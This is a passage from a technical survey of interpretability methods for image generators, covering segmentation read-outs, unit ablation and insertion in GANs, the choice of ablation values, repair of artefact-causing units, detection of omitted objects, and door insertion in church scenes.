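The direct comparison strongly favours contrastive features, but every failure of the latent search lowers StyleGAN's score. After retraining, the two are practically level. Saha and colleagues conclude that contrastive features perform better, based on a larger classifier that also uses neighbouring pixels. With this classifier, contrastive features lead after retraining by 0.4 points on the 34-part faces, 1.2 on cars and 0.2 on cats, no more than the spread between test folds.

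Their argument about training time is stronger. They estimate that contrastive training was about seven times faster than training StyleGAN and eleven times faster than training StyleGAN2. The estimate relies on a rough conversion between different graphics cards, and part of the speedup probably comes from training on 512×512 pictures, where StyleGAN used 1024×1024.

Training the contrastive network on StyleGAN's pictures instead of photographs lowered its direct score from 51.6 to 38.7 on faces and from 61.4 to 42.7 on cars. Either the generator leaves out some of the variety in the photographs, or its pictures contain artefacts that make them too easy to tell apart.

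Manerikar and Kak (2023) later combined the two methods in *Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images*. They used contrastive clustering to compress StyleGAN's pixel vectors before training on one labelled picture, arguing that a vector with thousands of entries is too large to learn from a single example. On five benchmarks, their weighted IoU averaged 1.02% higher than that of earlier methods, and labelling was 4.5 times faster.

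### What a successful read-out proves

Xu and Zheng call it "unsurprising" that the labels can be recovered at all, since one could always run the rest of the generator and segment the resulting image. It is more informative that a single matrix is nearly enough to recover them, because this means the classes are already almost separated in the activations.

A classifier can label an object accurately even if the generator doesn't use the direction in T to draw it. Suppose two units always rise and fall together over trees, and the next layer has a large weight on the first and a weight of zero on the second. A classifier that uses only the second unit will label trees perfectly, yet forcing that unit to zero would leave every tree in place. The classifier would be just as accurate if the second unit did draw the trees.

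Stacking all the layers adds to the problem, because the last few are close to the finished pixels and a classifier may be recognising grass there by its colour and texture. In aligned faces, position alone partly predicts the label, and activations may well carry information about position. The contrastive results show that eyes can be decoded about as well from the features of a network that has never drawn an eye, so decoding eyes from a generator is weak evidence about how it draws them.

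Xu and Zheng used their read-out for editing by searching for a new latent vector whose picture matched a mask the user had drawn. Changing the latent vector changes the activations throughout the generator, so this doesn't test whether the directions in T have any effect of their own.

Single-unit matching is roughly the special case in which a row of T has one nonzero weight. This restriction reduces coverage and makes outlines less sharp, but it also makes the result more specific. Randomly rotating the units of AlexNet destroyed most of the single-unit matches. A linear read-out would lose nothing under such a rotation, because T could include the inverse rotation. The read-out can therefore show that a layer separates trees from sky, but not that any particular unit matters. Both methods still need to be tested by switching units off, and single-unit matching at least identifies a specific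 candidate.

### The same read-out from diffusion models

*Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) applies the procedure to diffusion models. It adds some noise to a photograph, runs the denoising network on the result and keeps the activations from five blocks in the second half of the network. Doing this at three noise levels gives 8,448 numbers per pixel, and the voting ensemble from *DatasetGAN* classifies each pixel from these numbers. The method needs no latent search because the network takes the photograph as input.

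The middle blocks were the most informative, and low noise worked better than high noise. As the noise decreased, large objects became readable before small ones. Baranchuk and colleagues compared mean IoUs on real photographs, using between 20 and 40 labelled pictures per category:

| Method | Bedrooms | Faces | Cats | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DatasetGAN* | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| The same pipeline with a diffusion model | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
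| SwAV (contrastive clustering) | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion features, read directly | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

Diffusion features did best in every column, but they only narrowly beat the masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches, on faces, cats and horses. The table also supports Saha and colleagues more clearly than their own retrained scores do, because SwAV beats *DatasetGAN* by about 9 to 11 points on everything except faces, where the two are level.

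Reading a segmentation out of a diffusion model's feature maps gives even less evidence about how the model draws a picture. At low noise, the photograph is still largely visible in the input, so the network can respond to a horse that is already there, as a classifier does.

Diffusion features can also produce masks without any hand-labelled ones. *Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) uses the self-attention of Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. Self-attention is a table of how strongly each patch of the image draws on every other patch. Starting from a grid of points, the method spreads each point to the patches most strongly linked to it and stops at edges, which gives masks for parts as well as whole objects. Like the clusters of Collins and colleagues, the masks come without names.

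Hümmer and colleagues evaluated their masks by average recall, which reflects how many of the true regions the masks recover and how closely. Across five kinds of image, the masks scored 4.3 to 7.1 percentage points higher than those from UnSAM, the previous best method without labels. They then trained a smaller segmentation network on the masks and fine-tuned it on 100 hand-labelled images. This network reached 93.5% of the score of a reference network trained on 100,000 labelled images. When fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled images, it scored 1.4 points higher than the reference network.

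## Switching units off to remove an object

Bau and colleagues test whether a generator uses its tree units to draw trees by changing the units' activations partway through the computation, letting the later layers finish the picture and counting the tree pixels again. They keep the latent vector and all the weights the same, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the changed activations.

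### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

Choose a set of units U and a set of locations P in the feature map. Ablation forces those units to zero at those locations, and insertion forces them to high fixed values k. The rest of the feature map stays as it was:

$$x_a=f(0,\;r_{\text{rest}}),\qquad x_i=f(k,\;r_{\text{rest}})$$

As before, f is the part of the generator after the cut. For Bau and colleagues, U causes an object if the object disappears from x_a and appears in x_i. They measure this with the average causal effect, or ACE:

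$$\delta_{U\to c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]}$$

Here s_c is the segmenter's mask for class c, and the averages are over latent vectors and locations. The denominator is the object's frequency in unaltered pictures.

Suppose trees normally fill 20% of pixels, but fill 10% after ablation and 30% after insertion. Dividing by the usual 20% gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the ACE is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Suppose doors normally fill 1% of pixels, and the same experiment changes this to 0.5% and 1.5%. The raw difference is only 0.01, compared with 0.20 for trees, but the ACE is again 1.0. Without the division, common objects would tend to seem to have the strongest units.

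The ACE is also 1.0 if insertion doubles the trees to 40% and ablation does nothing, since 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Insertion can dominate the score for rare objects. Ablation can contribute at most 1, because it can't remove more of an object than there is, while insertion could in principle raise a door from 1% of pixels to many times that. A high ACE is therefore weak evidence that switching the units off will remove the object, so it helps to measure removal separately.

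### Why it takes a set of units

If two units can each make the later layers draw a tree, ablating either one alone leaves the tree in place, and ablating both removes it. Testing one unit at a time would show no effect for either. Such overlap is likely, since 65 units in a single layer match sofas. In his thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) started from the idea that one neuron represents one concept, which he called a simplification.

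Classifiers behave in a similar way. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a unit for beds in an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. They then removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced the remaining accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on the class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

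A generator's layer4 has 512 units, which form about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20, far too many to try. A greedy search would need only about 10,000 tests, each averaged over many pictures. But it could miss the two interchangeable tree units, because switching off either one has no effect until the other is also switched off.

### The search for causal units

Bau and colleagues instead adjust all the units at once. They give each unit u a strength α_u between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the unit alone and 1 applies the full ablation or insertion. At the chosen locations, the activations become

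$$\text{ablation: }(1-\alpha_u)\,r_u\qquad\qquad\text{insertion: }\alpha_u k_u+(1-\alpha_u)\,r_u$$

With a strength of 0.5, an activation of 4 and a k of 6, for example, partial ablation gives 2 and partial insertion gives 5. Because the strengths vary continuously, gradient descent can improve them. It looks for

$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_\alpha\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\big)$$

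where δ is the ACE at those strengths and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large strengths. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start each strength at the unit's IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. If the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.30, it starts at 1, and a unit with 0.15 starts at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of latent vectors and locations, and compute the ACE and its gradient.
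3. Adjust the strengths and clip any that have left the range from 0 to 1.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, keep the 20 largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

The penalty is meant to keep the number of units as small as possible. It shrinks strengths but usually leaves many of them slightly above zero, so much of the selection happens at the cut in step 4. Bau and colleagues chose 20 units for every class and model to make the comparisons fair, and nothing suggests that trees, doors and chairs each depend on exactly that many.

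The constant k has one value per unit for each class. It is the unit's average activation at locations where the class appears in the picture, with each location weighted by how much of it the class covers:

$$k_u=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_c(p)\,r_u(p)]}{\mathbb{E}[w_c(p)]}$$

Here w_c(p) is the fraction of location p that shows class c. If a unit's activation is 6 at a location filled by a tree and 3 at a location half filled by one, its k is (1 × 6 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 0.5) = 5. Setting all 512 units at a location to their k values tends to produce the object strongly, and the aim of the search is to find the few units responsible. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used each unit's 1% threshold from the labelling stage instead of k.

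Most locations provide little information about rare objects. A church picture, for example, has few places where a door is or could be, so a random batch of locations would be mostly sky, grass and trees. Bau and colleagues therefore take half of each batch from locations that already show the object, where ablation might remove it, and half from locations without the object where setting every unit to k makes it appear. They select locations this way only during the search. To measure the final effects, they ablate the units across the whole picture and insert them at single locations chosen uniformly at random.

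### Removing trees from churches

In 2020, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and ranked the layer4 units of the church generator by their IoU for trees. Zeroing the top 20 cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 random pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, the buildings did not change, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

This is good evidence that the tree units help draw trees. Switching off 4% of the layer's units removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects mostly intact. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so either the other 492 units can also draw trees or later layers can draw them from what is left. Bau writes in his thesis abstract that small sets of neurons "control the presence of specific objects", which slightly overstates the result for trees.

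The same paper reports a comparable test on the VGG-16 classifier. Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 53.5% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the other 492 units and keeping those 20 lowered it only to 77.7%. Accuracy and tree pixels are different measures, but how Bau and colleagues chose the units may also explain part of the contrast with the generator. They ranked the classifier's units by how much damage removing each one caused, and the generator's units by overlap.

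Ranking units by causal effect should therefore remove more trees than ranking them by IoU, because the search starts from the IoU ranking and changes it only to improve the score. But the score counts insertion as well as ablation, and a unit that adds trees well may not be needed for the trees already in the picture. In 2018, Bau and colleagues removed increasing numbers of tree units from a church generator in both orders and plotted the two curves, but did not quantify the gap. The 2020 result shows that the IoU ranking alone is enough to remove about half of the trees.

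The segmenter's errors affect all of these figures. A tree that shrinks to a bush could get another label and count as removed.

### Objects that resist removal

Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 causal units for each of five classes in a conference-room generator. They then switched off each class's units and measured what share of that class's pixels disappeared from 1,000 random pictures. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely disappeared.

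How easily an object can be removed also depends on the kind of scene the generator draws. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment on windows with generators for five scene types, choosing a new set of 20 units for each one. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Sometimes a painting or a similar object took a window's place. A segmenter would count that as a successful removal, although the generator still drew something rectangular on the wall.

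Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned to treat it as nearly mandatory in a scene. They argue that chairs define a conference room and that building codes require bedrooms to have windows. Possibly the later layers draw chairs by default when the signal for them is weak, because they have only ever produced conference rooms with chairs. The argument about building codes is less convincing than the one about chairs, because the generator learns from how many training photographs show a window, and a photograph of a bedroom can easily leave it out.

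The resistance could also come from redundant units. If 65 units help to draw sofas, removing 20 leaves 45, but removing 20 from an object with 25 units leaves only 5. Two findings support this explanation. The kitchen generator can draw windows while its window unit is inactive, and the dining-room generator has many table units. If the explanation is right, chairs and tables are hard to remove from conference rooms because the limit of 20 units is too low.

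The 2018 experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but raising the limit might. If redundancy is the cause, chairs should disappear once enough chair units are off, while the rest of the room stays intact. If the later layers draw chairs by default, chairs should keep appearing until the whole picture becomes unrecognizable. Another check would compare objects that have similar numbers of matching units but appear in different shares of the training photographs. Both explanations may well be partly right, since training is likely to devote more units to an object that appears in nearly every photograph.

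### Is zero the right value?

Ablation is meant to remove a unit's contribution, but setting the unit to zero may not affect later layers in the same way as the absence of a tree. Progressive GAN's nonlinear function lets small negative values through, so zero isn't even the lowest value a unit can take. If a unit is rarely near zero, forcing it there gives the next layer an input that was rare in training, and the result may come from that unusual input rather than from the loss of the unit's contribution. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a study of removing unwanted behaviour from a model, makes this point about zero and recommends the average as a better substitute for missing information.

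The difference is easiest to see by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average in a particular picture:

$$r_u=\mu_u+\delta_u$$

Zeroing removes both terms, while mean ablation sets r_u to μ_u and removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for language models.

Researchers have compared zeroing units with setting them to their mean mostly in other kinds of network, with conflicting results. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage in small image classifiers. This may be because units in such classifiers are often inactive, so zero is a more typical value than the mean. In language models, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was more disruptive,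 so the researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance.

Other proposals try to choose the replacement more carefully:

| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over many inputs |
| Peak ablation | The unit's most common value |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the model's performance least |
| Resample ablation | The unit's value on another input |

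*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) introduced peak ablation, and Li and Janson proposed the optimal constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a value the network itself produces.

Mean ablation can leave a faint signal for the object it is meant to remove. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on trees and 0 elsewhere, in a generator whose pictures are 20% trees, so its mean is 2. Setting it to 2 everywhere weakens the signal on the trees, but also adds a faint tree signal to the sky and the walls. The later layers can no longer use this unit to locate the trees, but they still receive a signal for trees. A better replacement might be the unit's average over locations without trees, which would be the counterpart of k. For this unit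 that average is 0, the same as zeroing, but for other units it could differ.

Bau and colleagues didn't compare zero with other values, but their pictures suggest that zero is not very disruptive in these generators. In the tree experiment, they set the 20 units to zero across the entire picture, including places that never had a tree, and the buildings there stayed the same. So the units there were either already close to zero or had little influence on what the later layers drew. We can't tell from the pictures how many trees disappeared because the tree signal was lost and how many because the later layers received an unusual input.

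Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, applied a version of resampling to image generators. They generated two pictures, copied the activations of a group of units from the second into the first, and ran the remaining layers. To form the groups, they measured which pixels changed when they replaced each unit, then clustered units with similar maps, which required no segmenter. In two simple face generators, this produced one group each for the background, the face and the hair. Swapping a group transferred its features to the other picture without visible seams.

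Even a swap can create an unusual input, because values that are each ordinary may form an unusual combination. Besserve and colleagues call a group of units modular if every combination of its values with those of the other units can occur in the unaltered network. Swapping the values of a modular group always gives a picture that the generator could have produced without the swap. A group is guaranteed to be modular if it and the remaining units depend on separate latent variables. A Progressive GAN doesn't meet this condition, since every layer4 unit depends on the whole latent vector.

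### The walls behind the trees

When Bau and colleagues removed trees in front of churches, the generator drew walls and windows in their place. They infer that the generator had already computed these parts and that the trees had covered them. They think this strongly suggests that the generator has a structured model of the scene that goes beyond the visible pixels.

The later layers could also have produced the wall after the ablation. Once the tree signal is gone, they receive a feature map with wall on both sides and no clear object in between, and the obvious way to make the picture realistic is to continue the wall. Ten layers of 3×3 convolutions lie between layer4 and the last layer, which converts the result to colour. Adding up their neighbourhoods, using the grid sizes given earlier, shows that a pixel can depend on layer4 activations up to 62 pixels away in every direction. The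 later layers could therefore fill a gap of about 120 pixels, nearly half the width of the picture, using only what is visible around it. They could also fill in windows that continue a regular row.

Later layers in other networks do compensate for changes to earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair in language models. In a third, deeper face generator, Besserve and colleagues had to swap matching groups of units in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect. They attribute this to the larger number of layers. The second layer may also have been rebuilding part of the original face from the units they left alone.

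Copying units between two pictures could distinguish between the two explanations for the walls. The test needs one picture of a church with a tree in front of plain brick, and another with a tree in front of a wall with windows. Switching off the tree units in the second picture first shows which windows appear. The next step is to return to the unaltered pictures, copy all 512 layer4 units at the second tree's locations into the first picture, and switch off the tree units there. If layer4 already contained the hidden wall, the second church's windows should appear in the middle of the brick. If the later layers fill the gap, the brick should continue.

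The position of a window would be better evidence than the colour of the wall. Every location in layer4 depends on the same latent vector, so the activations under a tree could easily carry the building's general colour without recording what is behind that tree. The windows could also appear in the second church's positions but in the first church's style, which would mean that layer4 holds a rough layout of the hidden wall and the later layers supply its appearance.

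## Finding and repairing faults in a generator

Ablation can remove defects as well as objects such as trees. Progressive GAN sometimes draws transparent churches, or bedrooms whose walls don't meet. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, labelled samples of its pictures by hand and found faults in about 17% of churches, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms. If particular units cause these faults, switching those units off should repair the pictures without retraining.

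### Flagging units by hand

Bau and colleagues tried this in 2018 with the 512 units of layer4. For each unit, they looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most strongly, and flagged the unit if those pictures had noticeable defects. They found 20 of these "artifact units" in about ten minutes, then set them all to zero.

Zeroing the flagged units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Crowd workers who compared edited pictures with the originals found the edited version more realistic in 72.4% of judgements when the flagged units were off, and in 49.9% when random units were off.

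Bau and colleagues measured FID on 10,000 pictures chosen because the flagged units were highly active in them, so these figures don't describe the generator's ordinary output. A typical picture activates those units less, so the repair can improve it less. A drop in FID on the chosen pictures can't establish the paper's claim that this simple change beats state-of-the-art GANs.

Pictures selected for activating the same few units are also probably more alike than a random sample, and FID gets worse when a collection lacks variety. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater variety. The human comparison avoids this problem because workers judged one pair of pictures at a time, so it is better evidence that the defects became less visible.

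### Scoring units automatically

To avoid the manual search, Bau and colleagues computed a separate FID for each unit. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, compared the 10,000 that activated it most with 50,000 real photographs. Most units scored well, but a few scored much worse.

The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one unit on average, so the score is clearly informative. Zeroing the automatically chosen units lowered FID to 27.6, almost as much as zeroing the manually chosen ones, and zeroing all 30 units on either list lowered it to 26.1. The ten shared units may account for most of the improvement, or the other units on each list may contribute to the same defects. Zeroing only the shared ten would help distinguish between these explanations.

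A unit can also get a bad FID because its pictures are unusual rather than faulty. Tousi and colleagues found that unit 134 in layer6 of a church generator had the fifth-highest FID of 512 units, although the pictures that activated it looked natural. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise faults:

1. People label 2,000 generated pictures as normal or faulty.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish normal pictures, faulty pictures and real photographs. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions with the most influence on a classifier's decision, then gives a rough mask of each fault.
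3. Each unit gets a "defective score", which is the IoU between its most active region and the mask, averaged over the faulty pictures.
4. The generator draws the picture again with the highest-scoring 20% of units weakened in each of the first six layers.

The last step multiplies a unit's activations by a factor that depends on its score d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$r_u\leftarrow 0.9\,(1-d_u)\,r_u$$

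A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation, and one with a score of 1 keeps none. Each layer takes the corrected output of the previous layer as its input. The discriminator's scores were not a reliable way to detect faults, because the scores for normal and faulty pictures overlapped heavily.

Tousi and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 faulty pictures from each of three Progressive GANs. The table gives FIDs, with normal pictures from the same generators for comparison:

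| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, unedited | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the highest FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective score off, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units weakened over six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, unedited | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The six-layer correction did best on all three. On faces, switching off the units with the highest FID made the pictures worse.

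Human raters then examined 500 corrected pictures from each generator. They relabelled 54.5% of churches, 53.0% of faces and 46.8% of bedrooms as normal, and judged that 86% to 96% had improved. These ratings don't match the FIDs very well. By FID, the corrected churches were almost as good as normal ones, yet raters found faults in nearly half of them. The faces' FID barely improved, but raters saw an improvement in 96% of them. FID probably misses local defects that people notice immediately, such as a stain on a forehead.

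Several units can contribute to one fault, so a fixed list can miss some of them. Tousi and colleagues removed one texture error by switching off 15 units they chose by hand, but neither automatic list of 20 units removed it. Longer lists damage other parts of the picture. In one church picture, a stain in the corner shrank as they switched off more units, but the trees and the building deteriorated. The six-layer method also removed people's glasses in some pictures where the fault was in the background, and it changed the angle of one face.

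### Repairs in StyleGAN2

Each layer of StyleGAN2 rescales its weights for every picture, so Tousi and colleagues couldn't use one list of units for all pictures and scored the units separately for each one. FID on 100 faulty faces fell from 117.91 to 113.08, but this is weak evidence because 100 pictures are far too few for a reliable FID.

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) ran a larger test in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* They defined a neuron as a single location in a unit's grid and counted how often each was active (above zero) across 30,000 latent vectors. They hypothesized that neurons active in at most 30% of pictures cause unusual content, including failed attempts to draw it. Their repair sets these rarely active neurons to zero wherever they are active, one layer after another, and needs no labels.

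Choi and colleagues labelled 10,000 generated faces by hand and tested the repair method on the 1,300 faulty ones, which had an FID of 48.9 before repair. As a baseline, they switched off a random 30% of the active neurons.

| Layers changed | FID, rare neurons off | FID, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 29.6 | 178.0 |
| 0, 1, 3 and 5 | 39.2 | 226.7 |

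The best setting improved FID by about 40%. But in layer 0 the targeted repair did slightly worse than the random one, so the evidence for the hypothesis comes from layers 1 and 3. The gap between 29.6 and 178.0 probably overstates the advantage of the targeted repair, because the random baseline may switch off many more neurons. The result also depends heavily on the definition of "rare". Extending it from 30% to 70% of pictures raised FID in the same three layers to 277.7.

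Rare neurons also contribute to variety. Choi and colleagues sorted 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces by how many rare neurons were active, and compared the 2,000 with the fewest and the 2,000 with the most. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover. The faces with the fewest active rare neurons had higher precision than those with the most (0.91 versus 0.76) but lower recall (0.22 versus 0.48). Many of the faulty pictures contained something like a hand, a hat or a microphone. Ablation can erase a distorted hand but doesn't draw a correct one, so it reduces faults partly by making the generator draw fewer unusual things.

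Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, proposed another signal that needs no labels. They measured how sharply a neuron's activation fell as they varied each number in the latent vector in turn. Neurons involved in defects tended to be active only in a small region around the current vector. A possible reason is that training keeps shrinking the region where a neuron makes pictures less convincing to the discriminator, but doesn't always eliminate it. Jeong and colleagues derive this only for a simplified case and leave the full explanation open.

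Jeong and colleagues weakened the units with the strongest signal and scored each picture by how close its features were to those of real photographs (higher is better). In StyleGAN2, the average score rose from 1.069 to 1.097 for faces, but only from 1.053 to 1.054 for horses. In Progressive GAN, it fell from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. They conclude that severe defects may need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation.

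### Objects the generator leaves out

Ablation can't fix a missing object, because it only removes things. Insertion needs the units' average activations at places where the object appears, and there are no such places if the generator never draws the object. Missing objects are also hard to notice, since a church with no people in front of it looks normal.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for a generator's faults by running a segmenter on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures and comparing the average area of each object class. A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

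They also combined the differences into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance. It uses the same formula as FID but replaces the classifier's features with the number of pixels in each object class:

| Bedroom pictures compared with real ones | Fréchet Segmentation Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

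The last row shows how much of the distance comes from sampling alone. StyleGAN came much closer to the real statistics than the older models did, but it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

If the segmenter finds too few "person" pixels, the generator may be leaving people out, or it may be drawing them so badly that the segmenter doesn't recognise them. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained people and, for each one, searched for the closest picture the generator could produce.

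Searching over latent vectors didn't work well enough, because a poor match could mean that the search had failed. They therefore cut the generator as before, into early layers h and later layers f, and searched over the feature map r at the cut:

$$r^*=\arg\min_r\,\ell\big(f(r),x\big),\qquad x'=f(r^*)$$

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the reconstruction and ℓ measures the difference between them. Every picture the full generator can draw is f(r) for some r, so the full generator can't draw anything that f can't. But f might draw a person from a feature map that h never produces, so a reconstruction can reveal what the full generator can't draw, but not what it can.

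Bau and colleagues trained a second network to run the generator backwards one layer at a time. The search starts from this network's estimate of the latent vector, then adjusts the output of each early layer, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. On pictures the generator itself had made, the reconstructions were almost perfect, with a correlation above 99%.

When reconstructing photographs, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel lines of fences entirely, rather than drawing them badly. In some cases it substituted something familiar. The bedroom generator, for example, turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

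This is good evidence of omission, but not proof. The 99% figure comes from generated pictures, which are the easiest case because the second network learned from pictures like them. A photograph of a person could give the search a poor starting point, and the penalty would then keep it from reaching a feature map that works. A failed search is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the object statistics also show a shortage of people and don't depend on the search.

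People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet Bau and colleagues single out people as the class the generator ignores, so rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions. They don't explain why it happens. One plausible explanation is that leaving people out is safer for the generator than learning to draw them. The discriminator could easily reject a badly drawn person, but would be less likely to reject a church without people, since many real photographs show none.

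The segmenter can find omissions only among its 336 object classes. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced this list with 32,000 visual concepts that a sparse autoencoder learned from the features of an image-recognition network. A sparse autoencoder describes each input with a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They gave the captions of real photographs to four text-to-image diffusion models and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the photographs and in the generated pictures. Bird feeders, DVDs and the blank areas of documents appeared too weakly in some models' pictures, and palm trees and wooden backgrounds too strongly.

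These shortages don't prove that a model can't draw the object. If a photograph contains a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, a model generating an image from that caption may leave the feeder out.

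## Switching units on, and where an object can be inserted

Insertion can only add objects that the generator already draws. The church generator draws doors, so there are door activations to copy. Bau and colleagues forced a set of door units to high values at one place in the feature map and checked whether a door appeared. It did at some places on a building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree, even though the units and the forced values were the same.

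### The door experiment

The experiment takes place at layer4, where 512 units share an 8×8 grid:

1. Generate a church and keep its feature map.
2. Choose one of the 64 locations and force 20 door units to fixed high values there. Leave the rest of the feature map unchanged.
3. Let the later layers finish the picture, then use the segmenter to count door pixels that the original didn't have.
4. Record what the original picture showed at that location, such as a window, a tree or sky.
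5. Undo the change and move to another location.

Each insertion replaces 20 of the feature map's 32,768 numbers. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested every location in 10,000 pictures, which comes to 640,000 insertions. The 2018 study used the same basic procedure, with different units and values:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the 20 units | Search for the largest causal effect on doors | Highest IoU with doors |
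| Forced value of each unit | Its average activation where doors appear | The level it exceeds at 1% of positions |

The two forced values can differ a lot. Suppose doors cover 1% of positions, and a unit's activations range from 4 to 12 on doors, averaging 8, and stay near zero elsewhere. The 2018 rule sets this unit to 8, and the 2020 rule sets it to 4. Another unit might average 5 on doors but exceed 10 on windows, which cover more than 1% of positions. The 2018 rule sets that unit to 5, and the 2020 rule sets it to at least 10.

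The 2020 rule can therefore push hardest on units that mainly match something else. Such units could easily be among the 20, because a unit can rank high for doors even if its best match is "window". Both studies found the same overall pattern, which is reassuring because a quirk in one way of choosing units or values would probably not show up in the other. But both used the same kind of generator and segmenter, so a problem with either would affect both studies.

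### Which backgrounds accept a door

In 2018, Bau and colleagues found that switching on the door units had no effect at most locations. The locations where it did were on buildings, particularly where the original picture showed a window or bricks. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, a summary of a talk on the same work, describe an existing window as an especially good place for a door. The larger test in 2020 had similar results, with doors easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

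The three accounts of the failures differ slightly. The 2018 paper calls a door in the sky or on a tree impossible, the 2020 paper says "nearly impossible", and on the project page Bau and colleagues write that such insertions "typically" have no effect. The weaker wording is probably more accurate, since a few exceptions would be unsurprising among the hundreds of thousands of attempts behind the 2020 figures.

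When a door does appear, it fits the building. In the five church examples from 2018, the new doors vary in size, material, style and orientation to match their walls. The project page describes the same units producing a heavy, left-facing door in a big stone wall and a small, curtained, right-facing door in a little hut.

All of this variety must come from the rest of the feature map, because the 20 forced values are the same every time. The other 492 units at that location and the units around it presumably carry information about the wall's material and the direction it faces, which the later convolutions combine with the door signal. So the door units seem to specify only that there should be a door, while the later layers seem to determine what it looks like.

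The preference for windows has at least two possible explanations. Bau and colleagues describe a window as a plausible place for a door, which suggests that the generator has learned where doors go. But windows also resemble doors, since both are framed openings in a wall with similar proportions, so replacing one with the other may take only a small change. In a similar example from the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues add a dome to a church and it replaces the steeple.

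Comparing windows at different heights could distinguish these explanations. A church can have windows far up a tower, where a door makes no sense. If inserting a door works as well there as at ground level, the resemblance between doors and windows is the better explanation. If it works only near the ground, the generator has probably learned something about where doors go. Bau and colleagues group the results by what was at the location, so they count windows at all heights together.

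### New doors and larger doors

Door pixels can increase without a new door appearing. In one of the 2018 examples, Bau and colleagues strengthened a door that was already there, and it grew. Their measure counts the extra pixels the same way it counts those of a new door in a blank wall.

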